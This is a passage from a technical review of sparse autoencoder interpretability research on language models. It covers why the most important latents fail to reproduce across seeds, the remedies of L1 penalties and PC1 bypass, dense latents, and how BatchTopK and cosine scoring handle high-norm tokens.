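Researchers also judge individual latents by ablation. They set one latent to zero in the reconstruction, put the result back into the language model, and record how much the model's prediction error rises. Researchers who trace circuits rank latents by this increase to decide which ones to look at.

Delisle and Tan ranked every latent this way and checked whether it had a match in a dictionary from another seed, meaning a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 for 50 latents drawn at random. One would expect the most important latents to recur most reliably, since the model and the data ought to determine their directions.

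The problem affects only the very top of the ranking. Among the top 150 latents in these five models, 39% to 56% have a match, not far below the rate for the whole dictionary. Over all latents, importance and reproducibility are weakly positively correlated, with coefficients between 0.11 and 0.19.

That matters for a result that seems to contradict this one. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, also with $k = 64$, and found that reproducible latents carry most of the signal for reconstruction and prediction. They masked either $N$ stable latents, which recur in at least 95% of the other runs, or $4N$ unstable ones, which recur in at most 5%. They masked four times as many unstable latents to compensate for how rarely those fire, but masking the stable latents still did far more damage.

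Gerasimov and colleagues drew their latents at random, so their averages describe typical latents, while Delisle and Tan looked at extreme ones. A sceptic would doubt that this difference settles the question, because masking many unstable latents did little harm, and a large random sample should have included some of the damaging ones.

Their dictionaries were also more than five times as wide, but Delisle and Tan found that doubling the width in GPT-2 did not change the number of damaging latents. Some other difference in training may well explain why the two results differ.

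### How partly aligned latents rebuild PC1 together

The unmatched latents at the top of the ranking mostly point partly along PC1. Delisle and Tan measure this alignment by the squared cosine between a latent's decoder direction and PC1:

$$a_j = (d_j^\top v_1)^2$$

Latents whose alignment with PC1 is below 0.01 recur at the normal rate for their dictionary. Above a threshold of 0.01 or 0.03, depending on the model, the rate drops to between 0% and 2.6%. Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles, because together they cover PC1. Each model has 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its live latents, and they account for 2 to 66 times their proportional share of the total ablation damage. Five of the ten dictionaries also contain at least one latent with an alignment of 0.6 or more, which nearly coincides with PC1 and recurs in every run.

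A case with two latents shows how tiles work. Let $u$ be any direction at right angles to PC1, and let two latents have the decoder directions

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\; v_1 \pm \sin\theta\; u$$

If both latents take the value $a / (2\cos\theta)$, the parts along $u$ cancel and the sum is exactly $a\,v_1$. This works for any $u$ and any $\theta$ less than a right angle, so there are infinitely many perfect solutions. Two training runs can therefore reconstruct the same PC1 with very different latents.

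If the component along PC1 has length 1,000 and $\cos\theta = 0.2$, an alignment of 0.04, then each latent takes the value 2,500. Each contributes 500 along PC1 and about 2,450 along $u$, with opposite signs along $u$ for the two latents. Setting one of them to zero leaves an error of length 2,500, nearly all of it along $u$, where the original activation had no component. Setting both to zero leaves an error of only 1,000. A tile can therefore look very important when it is removed alone, because its partner's contribution along $u$ is no longer cancelled.

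Delisle and Tan tested this on the trained dictionaries by removing only the part of each top-50 latent's contribution that lies outside PC1. This left the reconstruction of PC1 intact but caused 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole contributions in GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models. In GPT-2, removing only the part along PC1 caused about 1% of that damage. They also divided the sum of the squared lengths of the individual contributions outside PC1 by the squared length of their sum. Without cancellation this ratio is about 1, as it was for random sets of latents. For groups of PC1-aligned latents, it ranged from 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B to 457 in Qwen.

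When they removed all of Qwen's top 50 at once, the balance shifted as the two-latent case predicts. The parts along PC1 now did more damage than the parts outside it, raising the prediction error by 4.4 nats against 2.0. (A nat is the unit of cross-entropy when the logarithm is natural.)

Tiles also occupy places that other latents could use. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active latents have an alignment of at least 0.01. On ordinary tokens, the count is about 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B, but 27 in Qwen, so in Qwen tiles occupy many of these places throughout the text.

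### Why an L1 penalty changes the outcome

TopK limits how many latents are active and puts no price on their values. In the isolated case, one aligned latent and two tiles both give zero error within the limit, so the loss cannot separate them. An L1 penalty can. Suppose $x = \sum_j z_j d_j$ with non-negative values and decoder directions of length one, and let $\hat{u} = x / \lVert x \rVert$. Taking the dot product of both sides with $\hat{u}$ gives

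$$\lVert x \rVert = \sum_j z_j\,(\hat{u}^\top d_j) \le \sum_j z_j$$

because no cosine exceeds 1. The two sides are equal only if every active latent points exactly along $x$. The two tiles above have values that sum to 5,000, against 1,000 for a single aligned latent, so their L1 penalty is five times as high.

Delisle and Tan added a penalty $\beta \lVert z \rVert_1$ to the TopK loss on GPT-2 and trained five seeds at each strength. The share of the top 50 with a match rose from 6.4% without the penalty to 14.8% at $\beta$ = 0.03, 52.1% at 0.1 and 94.9% at 0.3. At $\beta$ = 0.3, L0 fell only from 64.00 to 63.47, and content FVU from 0.1394 to 0.1387.

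The number of latents with intermediate alignment grew from 65 to about 1,300 per dictionary, whereas the proof suggests that a single aligned latent would replace them. They still made up 73% of the top 50, but 72% of them now recurred, up from 3%. The parts of the top latents outside PC1 also became more similar between seeds, with the average cosine rising from 0.17 to 0.83. The penalty therefore seems to make training converge on the same combination each time, though that combination still includes many latents.

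Comparing different kinds of autoencoder supports the same conclusion. With a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty, 95% to 100% of the top 50 had a match in every model tested. With TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU (which gives each latent its own activation threshold), the top 50 had matches less often than the dictionary as a whole in models where PC1 holds at least 93% of the variance. Gated autoencoders provide a sharper test because they compute separately whether a latent fires and how large its value is, and their usual penalty acts only on whether it fires. In GPT-2, 11% of their top 50 had a match. A penalty on the values raised that to 98%, and at a weaker setting it worked almost as well when it updated only the parameters that set the values.

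A penalty that is too strong can switch off almost all the latents. In a separate set of GPT-2 runs with gradient clipping, $\beta = 0.3$ left an average of 0.05 active latents per token.

When Delisle and Tan initialised one latent along PC1 and trained with the ordinary TopK loss, the median number of tiles fell from 65 to one, and the share of the top 50 with a match rose from 5.5% to 68%. If tiles lowered the loss, training would have brought them back, so they probably result from the usual initialisation. But the change also raised content FVU from 0.149 to 0.165 and reduced the number of live latents from 2,864 to 2,106. The lost latents may explain the higher error, since a half-width dictionary with about 1,530 live latents had a content FVU of 0.176.

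### Taking PC1 out before training

The remedy that Delisle and Tan propose, which they call bypass, keeps PC1 away from the autoencoder altogether:

1. Compute the mean $\mu$ and the direction $v_1$ from the training activations.
2. Subtract the mean from each activation, then subtract its component along PC1.
3. Train the autoencoder on what remains, with the usual loss.
4. Add the mean and the original PC1 component back to the output before it enters the language model.

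With $P = v_1 v_1^\top$ as the projection onto PC1, the full reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \mu + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}\, z\big((I - P)(x - \mu)\big) + P(x - \mu)$$

The last term passes one number per token around the autoencoder uncompressed, so the language model still receives the large values it depends on.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so Delisle and Tan also tried a shortcut for existing dictionaries. They left the autoencoder unchanged and excluded from the ranking all latents with an alignment of 0.01 or more, which were 0.7% to 3.9% of the live latents. The table shows the percentage of latents with a match in another run, and the last column shows the fall in content FVU under bypass.

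| Model | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50 after dropping aligned latents | Top 50 with bypass | Fall in content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48% | 6% | 95% | 99.5% | 33.9% |
| GPT-2 | 47% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63% | 6% | 90% | 92% | 1.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62% | 4% | 96% | 95.5% | 1.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 49% | 13% | 87% | 83% | 1.4% |
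| Pythia-70M | 47% | 47.5% | 81.5% | 81% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58% | 87% | 96% | 93.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 92% | 92% | 94.5% | 0.8% |

The shortcut works about as well as retraining for choosing latents. It cannot improve the reconstruction, but outside Qwen there was at most 4.9% to gain. Running the language model on the reconstruction degrades its performance. Bypass reduced that degradation by 44% in Qwen, but by only 0.6% to 11% elsewhere.

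Bypass has an unfair advantage in this comparison because it uses the PC1 number in addition to 64 latents. With 63 latents plus PC1, it kept 99.4% of the improvement in Qwen and 68% to 80% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. Most of the gain therefore comes from slots that tiles no longer occupy. In Qwen, two thirds of the gain is on the tokens with the largest norms. In GPT-2, 84% is on ordinary tokens, because they are seventy times as numerous as the high-norm tokens, even though the error on each shrinks by only 2%.

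Delisle and Tan replaced the bypassed PC1 value with its average at each token position. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, the prediction error barely changed, so these models' predictions depend little on anything in PC1 beyond what position already determines. In Qwen, the error rose from 2.6 to 4.4 nats, much less than the 8.4 it reached when they replaced PC1 with its overall mean. Qwen's PC1 therefore also carries information that varies between texts at the same position, and bypassing PC1 leaves that information unexplained.

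The ranking method also affects how severe the original problem appears. Setting a tile to zero on a massive-activation token gives it an unnatural value. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each positive value with another positive value of the same latent, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 had a match even without bypass. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% did, compared with 95.5% with bypass. If a tile's values hardly vary, as one would expect where massive activations occur almost only at the first position, the replacement is close to the original value and the cancellation is preserved.

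### Whether the new top latents are more useful

A latent that recurs may still be uninterpretable. To test this, Delisle and Tan had one language model describe a latent from examples and another predict from the description where the latent would fire. They scored the predictions by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote the descriptions, bypass raised the score for the 100 most important latents from 0.47 to 0.73 in GPT-2 and from 0.55 to 0.73 in Pythia-1.4B. When Mistral-Small wrote them, the gains were only 0.05 and 0.07. With either model writing the descriptions, scores fell by about 0.09 in Llama-3.1-8B and about 0.04 in Gemma-2-2B. Randomly chosen latents scored much the same with and without bypass, which suggests that the gains come from replacing tiles among the most important latents and that the dictionary as a whole is no easier to interpret.

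Delisle and Tan trained simple probes on 20 latents to recognise sentiment, news topic and emotion, and bypass changed the probes' average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. They chose the latents that best predicted the label, and tiles would seldom be among them.

The clearest practical difference was in steering, which means changing latent values to change the model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan picked five latents from each top 50 and copied their values from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse. An edit succeeded if the model switched between "is" and "are", and if copying from a sentence that differed only in another noun did not change the verb. Edits using latents from the original top 50 never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen, and neither did edits using random latents.

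| Model | Original top 50 | Aligned latents dropped | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

Excluding tiles lets useful latents into the list, but the success rate stays low in most of these models. On a harder task, naming the person who receives something in a sentence, nearly all rates were below 4% regardless of method. Only GPT-2 did better, at about 10% to 12% after the correction.

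### Released dictionaries and the Gemma exception

Most people use dictionaries that someone else has trained, and the ratio of content FVU to total FVU varies widely among these. Delisle and Tan computed this ratio for several public collections and found medians between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, 1.49 for a Pythia dictionary, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope. The Qwen Scope figure is misleading by itself because its developers left extreme-norm activations out of training. When the evaluation also leaves them out, the ratio drops to about 1.03 at the early and middle layers.

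The ratio depends heavily on the length of the text pieces used for evaluation. For the same Pythia-160M dictionary, it was 8.1 on 128-token pieces, 3.0 on 512-token pieces and 1.5 on 2,049-token pieces. PC1's share of the variance fell from 88% to 33% over that range, while content FVU fell only from 0.19 to 0.18. Delisle and Tan's main experiments use short pieces, in which first positions make up a larger share of the tokens, so their dominance factors are probably higher than a user with long documents would find.

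The effect also depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds 93% of the variance at layer 12 and 11% at the last layer, where 96% of the top 50 already had a match without bypass. The effect also occurs in the image model DINOv2, where PC1 holds 96% of the variance and content FVU is 26 times total FVU, although bypass lowers content FVU by only 3%.

Neither Gemma-2 model shows the reproducibility problem when latents are ranked by ablation. PC1 holds 70% to 78% of their variance, and 87% to 92% of their top 50 latents have a match, compared with 58% for their whole dictionaries. This supports the view that the problem grows with PC1's share of the variance, but the result depends on the ranking method. When Delisle and Tan ranked latents by multiplying each latent's value by the gradient of the loss, the share with a match was only 45.5% in Gemma-2-2B and 16% in Gemma-2-9B.

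### Latents that fire on much of the text

Tiles are a product of how training happens to divide up one direction. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Xiaoqing Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) argues that lacking a clear, rare trigger doesn't make a dense latent such a product too. The paper defines dense latents as those active on more than 10% of tokens.

Their main test used layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained an autoencoder, found the subspace that its dense latents span, set the activations to zero in that subspace and trained a new autoencoder on the result. If dense latents were a by-product of training, new ones should have appeared, but very few did. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. The test shows that something in the activations gives rise to dense latents, but not that each latent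 represents one meaningful property, since removing PC1 from GPT-2 makes the tiles vanish in the same way.

Dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues score this for latent $i$ by multiplying the cosine similarities of the encoder rows and of the decoder directions, and taking the largest product over all other latents:

$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\; \cos\!\big(w_i^{\text{enc}}, w_j^{\text{enc}}\big)\,\cos\!\big(d_i, d_j\big)$$

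For an exactly opposite pair, both cosines are $-1$ and the score is 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but none were found. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. This is because latent values cannot be negative, so representing a quantity that takes both signs requires one latent for each sign.

Some of these pairs have identifiable functions. In early layers, several track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. At layer 25, a fifth of the dense latents (21) raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Another 40% lie partly in directions that have almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing one such pair lowered the entropy of the prediction, a measure of the model's uncertainty. The effect shrank when Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues held the RMSNorm scaling fixed, so the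 model appears to use the length of this component to adjust its confidence.

One pair of latents in their dictionaries reconstructs most of PC1, with a cosine above 0.75, but they could not say what it means. Changing L0 or the dictionary size neither removed such latents nor added many more. Delisle and Tan's dictionary for Gemma-2-2B likewise contains two latents that nearly coincide with PC1, while none of their other nine dictionaries contains more than one. The two papers' results therefore agree on the model they share, a model in which tiles do little harm.

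Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found. They also acknowledge that the latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the properties the model uses, because latents that are nearly always active together can be mixed and still give the same reconstruction. The same ambiguity leads to tiles, but here it involves several directions.

How often a latent fires is a poor guide to whether it is a tile. In Llama-3.1-8B, 62 latents divide PC1 among themselves and only 3% of them recur, but they fire almost exclusively on the beginning-of-sequence token, so their firing rates look like those of ordinary sparse latents.

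## How high-norm tokens take over the choice of active latents

A token's norm affects a sparse autoencoder before the loss comes into play, because the encoder's scores grow with it. Leaving out the encoder bias, the score of latent $i$ on a token is

$$s_i(x) = w_i^\top x_c = \lVert w_i \rVert\, \lVert x_c \rVert \cos(w_i, x_c), \qquad x_c = x - b_{\text{pre}}$$

where $w_i$ is the latent's encoder row. Only the cosine measures how well the token's direction fits the latent. TopK compares scores within one token, so $\lVert x_c \rVert$ multiplies all of them equally and their ranking stays the same. BatchTopK compares scores across tokens, and there the norm doesn't cancel.

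### Two tokens and four places

For example, in a batch of two tokens with $k = 2$, BatchTopK keeps four latent values in total. The small token has norm 10, and its best latents have cosines of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The large token has norm 100 and fits its latents less well, with cosines of 0.6, 0.2, 0.12 and 0.1. If all encoder rows have length one, the scores are 8, 5 and 3 for the small token and 60, 20, 12 and 10 for the large one. BatchTopK gives all four places to the large token, because even its fourth latent, with a cosine of 0.1, outscores the small token's best latent, with a cosine of 0.8.

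The table gives the squared errors, assuming that the latents are perpendicular and that each active one takes the value that reduces the error most.

| Selection rule | Places (small, large) | Error, small token | Error, large token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK on inner products | 0, 4 | 100 | 5,756 | 5,856 |
| TopK on inner products | 2, 2 | 11 | 6,000 | 6,011 |
| BatchTopK on cosines | 3, 1 | 2 | 6,400 | 6,402 |

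BatchTopK on inner products reconstructs the small token with only the bias, yet gives the lowest total squared error. When latents are perpendicular, a latent with score $s$ removes $s^2$ from the squared error, so keeping the largest scores in the batch minimises the batch's squared error. The selection rule therefore favours large tokens for the same reason as the loss does, and changing only the loss leaves that preference in the encoder.

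*Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference between TopK and BatchTopK with Lagrange multipliers, which here represent how much one more active latent must reduce the error to be included. TopK has a separate multiplier for each token and BatchTopK has one for the whole batch, so BatchTopK activates latents wherever they reduce the error most.

The fixed threshold $\theta$ that replaces the ranking after training also favours large tokens. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) sets it to the average, over several batches, of the smallest value that survived. A latent is then active whenever

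$$\cos(w_i, x_c) > \frac{\theta}{\lVert w_i \rVert\,\lVert x_c \rVert}$$

With $\theta = 9$ and rows of length one, a latent needs a cosine of 0.9 to pass on the small token but only 0.09 on the large one. Nothing limits how many latents can pass on the large token.

The flexible budget is useful because some tokens need more latents than others, and Bussmann and colleagues found that it improved reconstruction on Gemma 2 2B. But a token's norm is a poor measure of how many latents it needs. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, call the result an "activation lottery", in which rare, very large values crowd out more informative ones. They first select a pool of candidate latents, scoring each by the norm or entropy of its values across the batch, and then rank values only within that pool. The norm score sums squared values, so a few high-norm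 tokens could still determine which latents enter the pool.

### A score with an adjustable share of norm

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, change the score itself and let training set how much the norm counts:

$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\lVert x_c \rVert^{a} \cos(x_c, w_i) + b_{\text{enc},i}$$

At $a = 1$ this is the inner product with a row of length one, times a constant. At $a = 0$ the norm drops out. At $a = 0.26$, roughly the value that training reached, each token in the example above gets two places. Since RMSNorm removes the norm, they argue, a latent that responds to norm tracks something the model barely uses. (Swapping the directions of two tokens also changed the model's output far more than swapping their norms.)

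The norm can't be left out, because the decoder has to rebuild activations at full length. Cosines never exceed 1, while activations at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B have a typical length of about 407. The learned scale fixes this mismatch. An early version without it, which scored latents by cosine alone, explained 0.9% of the variance at that layer, and 97% of its latents died.

A second version gives each latent its own exponent, $a_i = a_{\text{base}} + \delta_i$. When Naihin and Stambler left out the shared base, 83% of the latents at layer 27 died, compared with 0.4% when they included it. Without the base, the exponents grew for latents that fired slightly more often early in training. This raised those latents' scores on high-norm tokens, which raised the threshold for the whole batch. The other latents fell below the threshold and stopped receiving gradient.

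In the main runs, the single exponent ended at 0.258 and the separate ones averaged 0.076, with none above 0.5. Naihin and Stambler take this as independent confirmation that training favors direction over size. But every exponent started at zero, which weakens the evidence, and they leave testing other starting values to future work. At layer 27, the average exponent was about 0.01 after 5 million tokens, 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million, so it may still have been rising when training ended.

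### What the probes found

The main comparison uses layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, 500 million tokens of web text and 65,536 latents, with BatchTopK at $k = 80$. All versions include AuxK, the extra loss that revives dead latents. Naihin and Stambler judged the dictionaries by sparse probing. For each labelled property, they picked the latent that best predicted the label and measured the accuracy of a linear classifier whose only input was that latent.

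| | Inner product | One exponent | Exponent per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Accuracy, best single latent | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| Accuracy, best five latents | 0.789 | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| Latents judged interpretable | 20.1% | 21.3% | 19.2% |

The first two rows are averages over three seeds, whose spread is about a point or less, so the 14.6-point gain from 0.667 to 0.813 is not noise. The gain varies widely across the eight tasks. In the seed with a full breakdown, using an exponent per latent raised accuracy from 0.644 to 0.992 for recognising languages and from 0.515 to 0.813 for programming languages. Accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points on three biography tasks, 3 points on news topics and 0.3 points on product categories, but fell by 3.5 points on sentiment.

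Naihin and Stambler then looked for latents that the two dictionaries share. They counted two latents as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine above 0.7 and their values across tokens had a correlation of at least 0.7. Of the 64,450 live latents in the standard dictionary, 8,661 had a match. The other 55,789 had 86% of their activations on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, compared with 57% for the unmatched latents of the cosine dictionary. When the probes could use only matched latents, the gap in single-latent accuracy in that seed fell from 14.9 points to 2.0.

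Naihin and Stambler conclude that the standard autoencoder uses most of its dictionary for norm detectors and never learns the missing content. There are good reasons to doubt the second claim. Delisle and Tan found that many latents fail to recur even between two seeds of the same autoencoder, and Naihin and Stambler don't report how many recur under their own matching rule. Their rule also requires a correlation, which depends mostly on the largest values, so a standard latent that detects the same property as a cosine latent would fail if it also took very large values on a few high-norm tokens. In a sample of latents, 31% had a match by direction alone, more than twice the share that passed both tests.

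Their own experiment with swapping scores is even harder to reconcile with the claim. They trained both kinds of autoencoder on 50 million tokens, froze the weights, and then used each one's score to choose active latents from the other's dictionary.

| Trained with | Read with | Variance explained | Accuracy, best single latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | Inner product | 0.709 | 0.694 |
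| Inner product | Cosine | 0.599 | 0.763 |
| Cosine | Cosine | 0.707 | 0.766 |
| Cosine | Inner product | 0.612 | 0.698 |

Probe accuracy depends almost entirely on whether the latents are read with the inner product or with cosine similarity. So at this training length, the standard encoder had already learned directions as useful to the probes as the cosine encoder's, but the inner product obscured them. However, swapping the score makes reconstruction much worse for both encoders.

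### Whether the variance scores fit together

Naihin and Stambler report that, on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, the standard autoencoder's reconstructions are 9.5 times as long as the inputs and its variance explained is −183.5. These figures are hard to reconcile with the same autoencoder explaining 77% of the variance over all tokens.

The paper defines variance explained as one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance, "computed per token and aggregated". The appendices with the main scores and the quartile scores don't give the aggregation rule. A footnote offers the explanation that each quartile's score divides the error by the variance within that quartile, which for the top quartile is small compared with the variance of all tokens, so that quartile's large error adds little to the total.

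We can check this. Let $V$ be the variance over all tokens and $V_4$ the variance within the top quartile. The mean squared error in that quartile is $184.5\,V_4$, and it covers a quarter of the tokens. If the overall score pools all tokens, the total error is $0.23\,V$, and the top quartile's part of it cannot be larger:

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 184.5\, V_4 \le 0.23\, V \quad\Rightarrow\quad V_4 \le 0.005\, V$$

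But the top quartile contains the longest centred activations, so their mean squared length is at least that of all centred activations, which is at least the overall variance. $V_4$ would therefore be at most half a percent of the quartile's mean squared length. A quarter of all tokens would have to share almost the same activation, differing from their common mean by about 7% of their length, which doesn't happen in ordinary text. The two scores do have different denominators, as noted in the footnote, but under pooling this cannot explain the discrepancy. A plain average of the four quartile scores doesn't explain it either, since it comes to −45.

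A few massive activations would explain it better. The unmatched standard latents activate on tokens with a mean norm of 9,689, which is 48 times the average token norm in the sample. At most one token in 48 can have a norm that large, because otherwise the average would be higher. Suppose such tokens account for nearly all the variance in the top quartile, and the autoencoder rebuilds them in the right direction but $c$ times too long. The quartile's variance explained is then about $1 - (c-1)^2$, which equals −183.5 at $c \approx 14.6$. A mix of these tokens and ordinary tokens rebuilt at roughly the right length could give an overall length ratio of 9.5.

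If this explanation is right, a pooled score that included those tokens would also be far below zero, so the 0.77 must come from a calculation that excludes them or one that extreme values barely affect, such as a median.

It would also be odd for training to leave such an error in place, since it would be by far the largest term in the loss. Perhaps the training data contained no such tokens, though the published recipe lists no filter. Or perhaps the fixed threshold lets through many more latents on these tokens than the batch ranking did. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) offers a precedent for the first possibility. It applied autoencoders trained on a base model to its chat version, and vice versa. They worked well on most tokens but failed on those with outlier norms. These were under 0.3% of tokens, mostly BOS and newlines,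 but they greatly inflated the average error and L0.

If this is right, the two autoencoders have "matched reconstruction" only on ordinary tokens, and the top-quartile figures mostly reflect a small fraction of that quartile. The probing gain doesn't depend on the variance scores, but the description of 55,789 latents as norm detectors depends heavily on where those latents fire.

### Giving every token the same weight in the loss

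Cosine scoring changes training in two ways at once. It changes which latents are active, and it also changes how strongly each token updates the encoder. For an active latent with decoder direction $d_i$ and an inner-product score, the gradient of the squared error $\lVert e \rVert^2$ is

$$\frac{\partial \lVert e \rVert^2}{\partial w_i} = -2\,(d_i^\top e)\, x_c$$

A token's norm affects the encoder row's gradient twice, once through $x_c$ and once through the error $e$, which is proportional to the norm if the relative error is the same on every token. A token with ten times the norm then produces a gradient a hundred times as large. The measured difference was smaller. For the median latent, gradients were 1.6 to 2.0 times as large on tokens in the top norm quartile as on those in the bottom quartile, compared with 0.8 to 1.0 times under cosine scoring.

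To separate the two effects, Naihin and Stambler kept the inner product and divided each token's loss by $\lVert x_c \rVert$ or by $\lVert x_c \rVert^2$. Dividing by $\lVert x_c \rVert^2$ makes tokens with the same relative error count equally, whatever their norm. After 50 million tokens, single-latent accuracy rose from 0.530 to 0.532 with division by the norm and to 0.536 with division by its square, while the cosine autoencoder reached 0.648. Over probes with one, two and five latents, reweighting closed between 1.9% and 6.8% of the gap to the cosine autoencoder.

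This is the most direct evidence on whether the squared-error weighting of tokens damages a dictionary, and it suggests that in this setting the loss by itself contributes little to the probing gap. Naihin and Stambler attribute this to BatchTopK, which still ranks latents by inner product and so gives large tokens the same places in the ranking as before. Similarly, in the two-token example, dividing the large token's error by 10,000 would still leave its four latents ahead of the small token's.

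The result is much weaker evidence about squared error in general. Reweighting tokens does not equalise the weight of different directions, or of common and rare features, and probing accuracy was the only outcome reported for the reweighted runs. Because the encoder still favoured high-norm tokens, the test also cannot show how much the loss would matter in an autoencoder whose selection rule ignored norm.

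The exact percentages also deserve some caution. The standard autoencoder scores 0.530 here, 0.694 in the score swap and 0.731 in a sweep over $k$, with the same stated model, layer, width, sparsity and number of tokens. Those baselines differ by more than the gap reweighting was meant to close. The variance explained is "≥ 0.97" in the description of this test but about 0.72 in the table that lists the same two accuracies.

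### Why the gap survives under TopK

TopK keeps exactly $k$ latents for every token, so it would remove the problem if competition between tokens were the only cause. Naihin and Stambler repeated the comparison with TopK and with AbsTopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values by absolute size. They added an inner-product version with encoder rows of length one. All these runs used 50 million tokens.

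| Selector | Score | Variance explained | Dead latents | Accuracy, best single latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Inner product | 0.723 | 0% | 0.530 |
| BatchTopK | Cosine | 0.726 | 0% | 0.648 |
| TopK | Inner product | 0.641 | 91.7% | 0.731 |
| TopK | Inner product, rows of length one | 0.680 | 80.5% | 0.645 |
| TopK | Cosine | 0.711 | 6.1% | 0.802 |
| AbsTopK | Inner product | 0.636 | 92.4% | 0.690 |
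| AbsTopK | Inner product, rows of length one | 0.670 | 0% | 0.668 |
| AbsTopK | Cosine | 0.692 | 6.2% | 0.827 |

Cosine scoring improves results by 11.8 points under BatchTopK but only 7.1 under TopK, as would be expected if competition between tokens causes part of the gain. Under AbsTopK, the gain is 13.7 points. The abstract of *Size Doesn't Matter* on the workshop's website attributes the problem to BatchTopK, while the full paper attributes it to the inner product under any selector. The full paper's explanation fits these numbers better.

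The length of a latent's encoder row also affects its score. Doubling the length doubles the score on every token, which affects the ranking of latents within a token. Fixing the row lengths revived every dead latent under AbsTopK but only some under TopK, and it didn't raise accuracy in either case. Naihin and Stambler attribute the remaining difference in accuracy to the input norm.

Under TopK, the norm cannot act through the ranking alone, because it multiplies every score on a token equally. Apart from the encoder bias, an inner product with rows of length one ranks the latents in the same order as the cosine score with a single exponent, yet the two reached accuracies of 0.645 and 0.802, respectively. The norm may also act through the latent's value, which still grows with the norm and which the probe uses directly, or through the gradient, which still favours high-norm tokens. Naihin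 and Stambler report the reweighted loss only for BatchTopK, so the loss remains a possible cause under TopK.

TopK also favours some latents for reasons unrelated to token norm. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the variance of a latent's score as $w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_i$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. Latents aligned with high-variance directions therefore have the most variable scores. A weaker latent that follows the same signal as a stronger one peaks on the same tokens, so it may never rank high enough to fire.

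### Where cosine scoring helps less

Naihin and Stambler recommend cosine scoring as the default for models with normalised inputs, but the benefit varies between models. Single-latent accuracy rose by only 3.4 points on Gemma-2-2B. Among Qwen3 models, the average gain was 5.3 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 11.7 at 4 billion and 9.2 at 8 billion. Widening the dictionary made no consistent difference to the gain.

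The drop in performance on the sentiment task may mean that norm carries some information about sentiment, as Naihin and Stambler suggest. The version with a single exponent, which keeps more of the norm in its score, did slightly better than the standard autoencoder on that task (0.924 against 0.915). Both figures come from one seed.

In three models with LayerNorm (Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and Falcon-7B), the advantage disappears at deep layers. A related measurement compares how well cosine and inner product predict the change in the model's output when a latent's direction is removed from the activation. In Pythia-2.8B, cosine was the better predictor for about 100% of latents at layer 8 and for 40% at layer 24. Naihin and Stambler suggest that subtracting the mean in LayerNorm lets some information about the norm through. They didn't test this, and LayerNorm divides out the norm just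 as RMSNorm does.

Interventions on the cosine dictionary have smaller side effects on other concepts. When Naihin and Stambler removed the 500 latents that best predicted a concept, the intended effect was similar in both dictionaries, at 0.44 for the standard one and 0.37 for the cosine one. The side effects were 0.30 for the standard dictionary and 0.017 for the cosine one.

However, the dictionaries were equally interpretable. In a describe-and-predict test like the one Delisle and Tan used, a language model succeeded on about a fifth of the 1,000 latents tested in each dictionary, whichever score the encoder used. If seven in eight standard latents responded only to norm, we would expect the standard dictionary to do worse. The result makes more sense if many of these latents detect ordinary properties of the text and also fire on tokens with very large norms.

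## Common tokens and rare concepts

Even if every token had the same norm, squared error would give common features more weight, because leaving out an isolated feature that fires with probability $p$ and size $a$ adds $p\,a^2$ to the expected loss. If a common feature comes in slightly different versions, extra latents for it can also lower the loss, and they take up dictionary space that could hold the first latents for rare features.

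### When a second version beats a new concept

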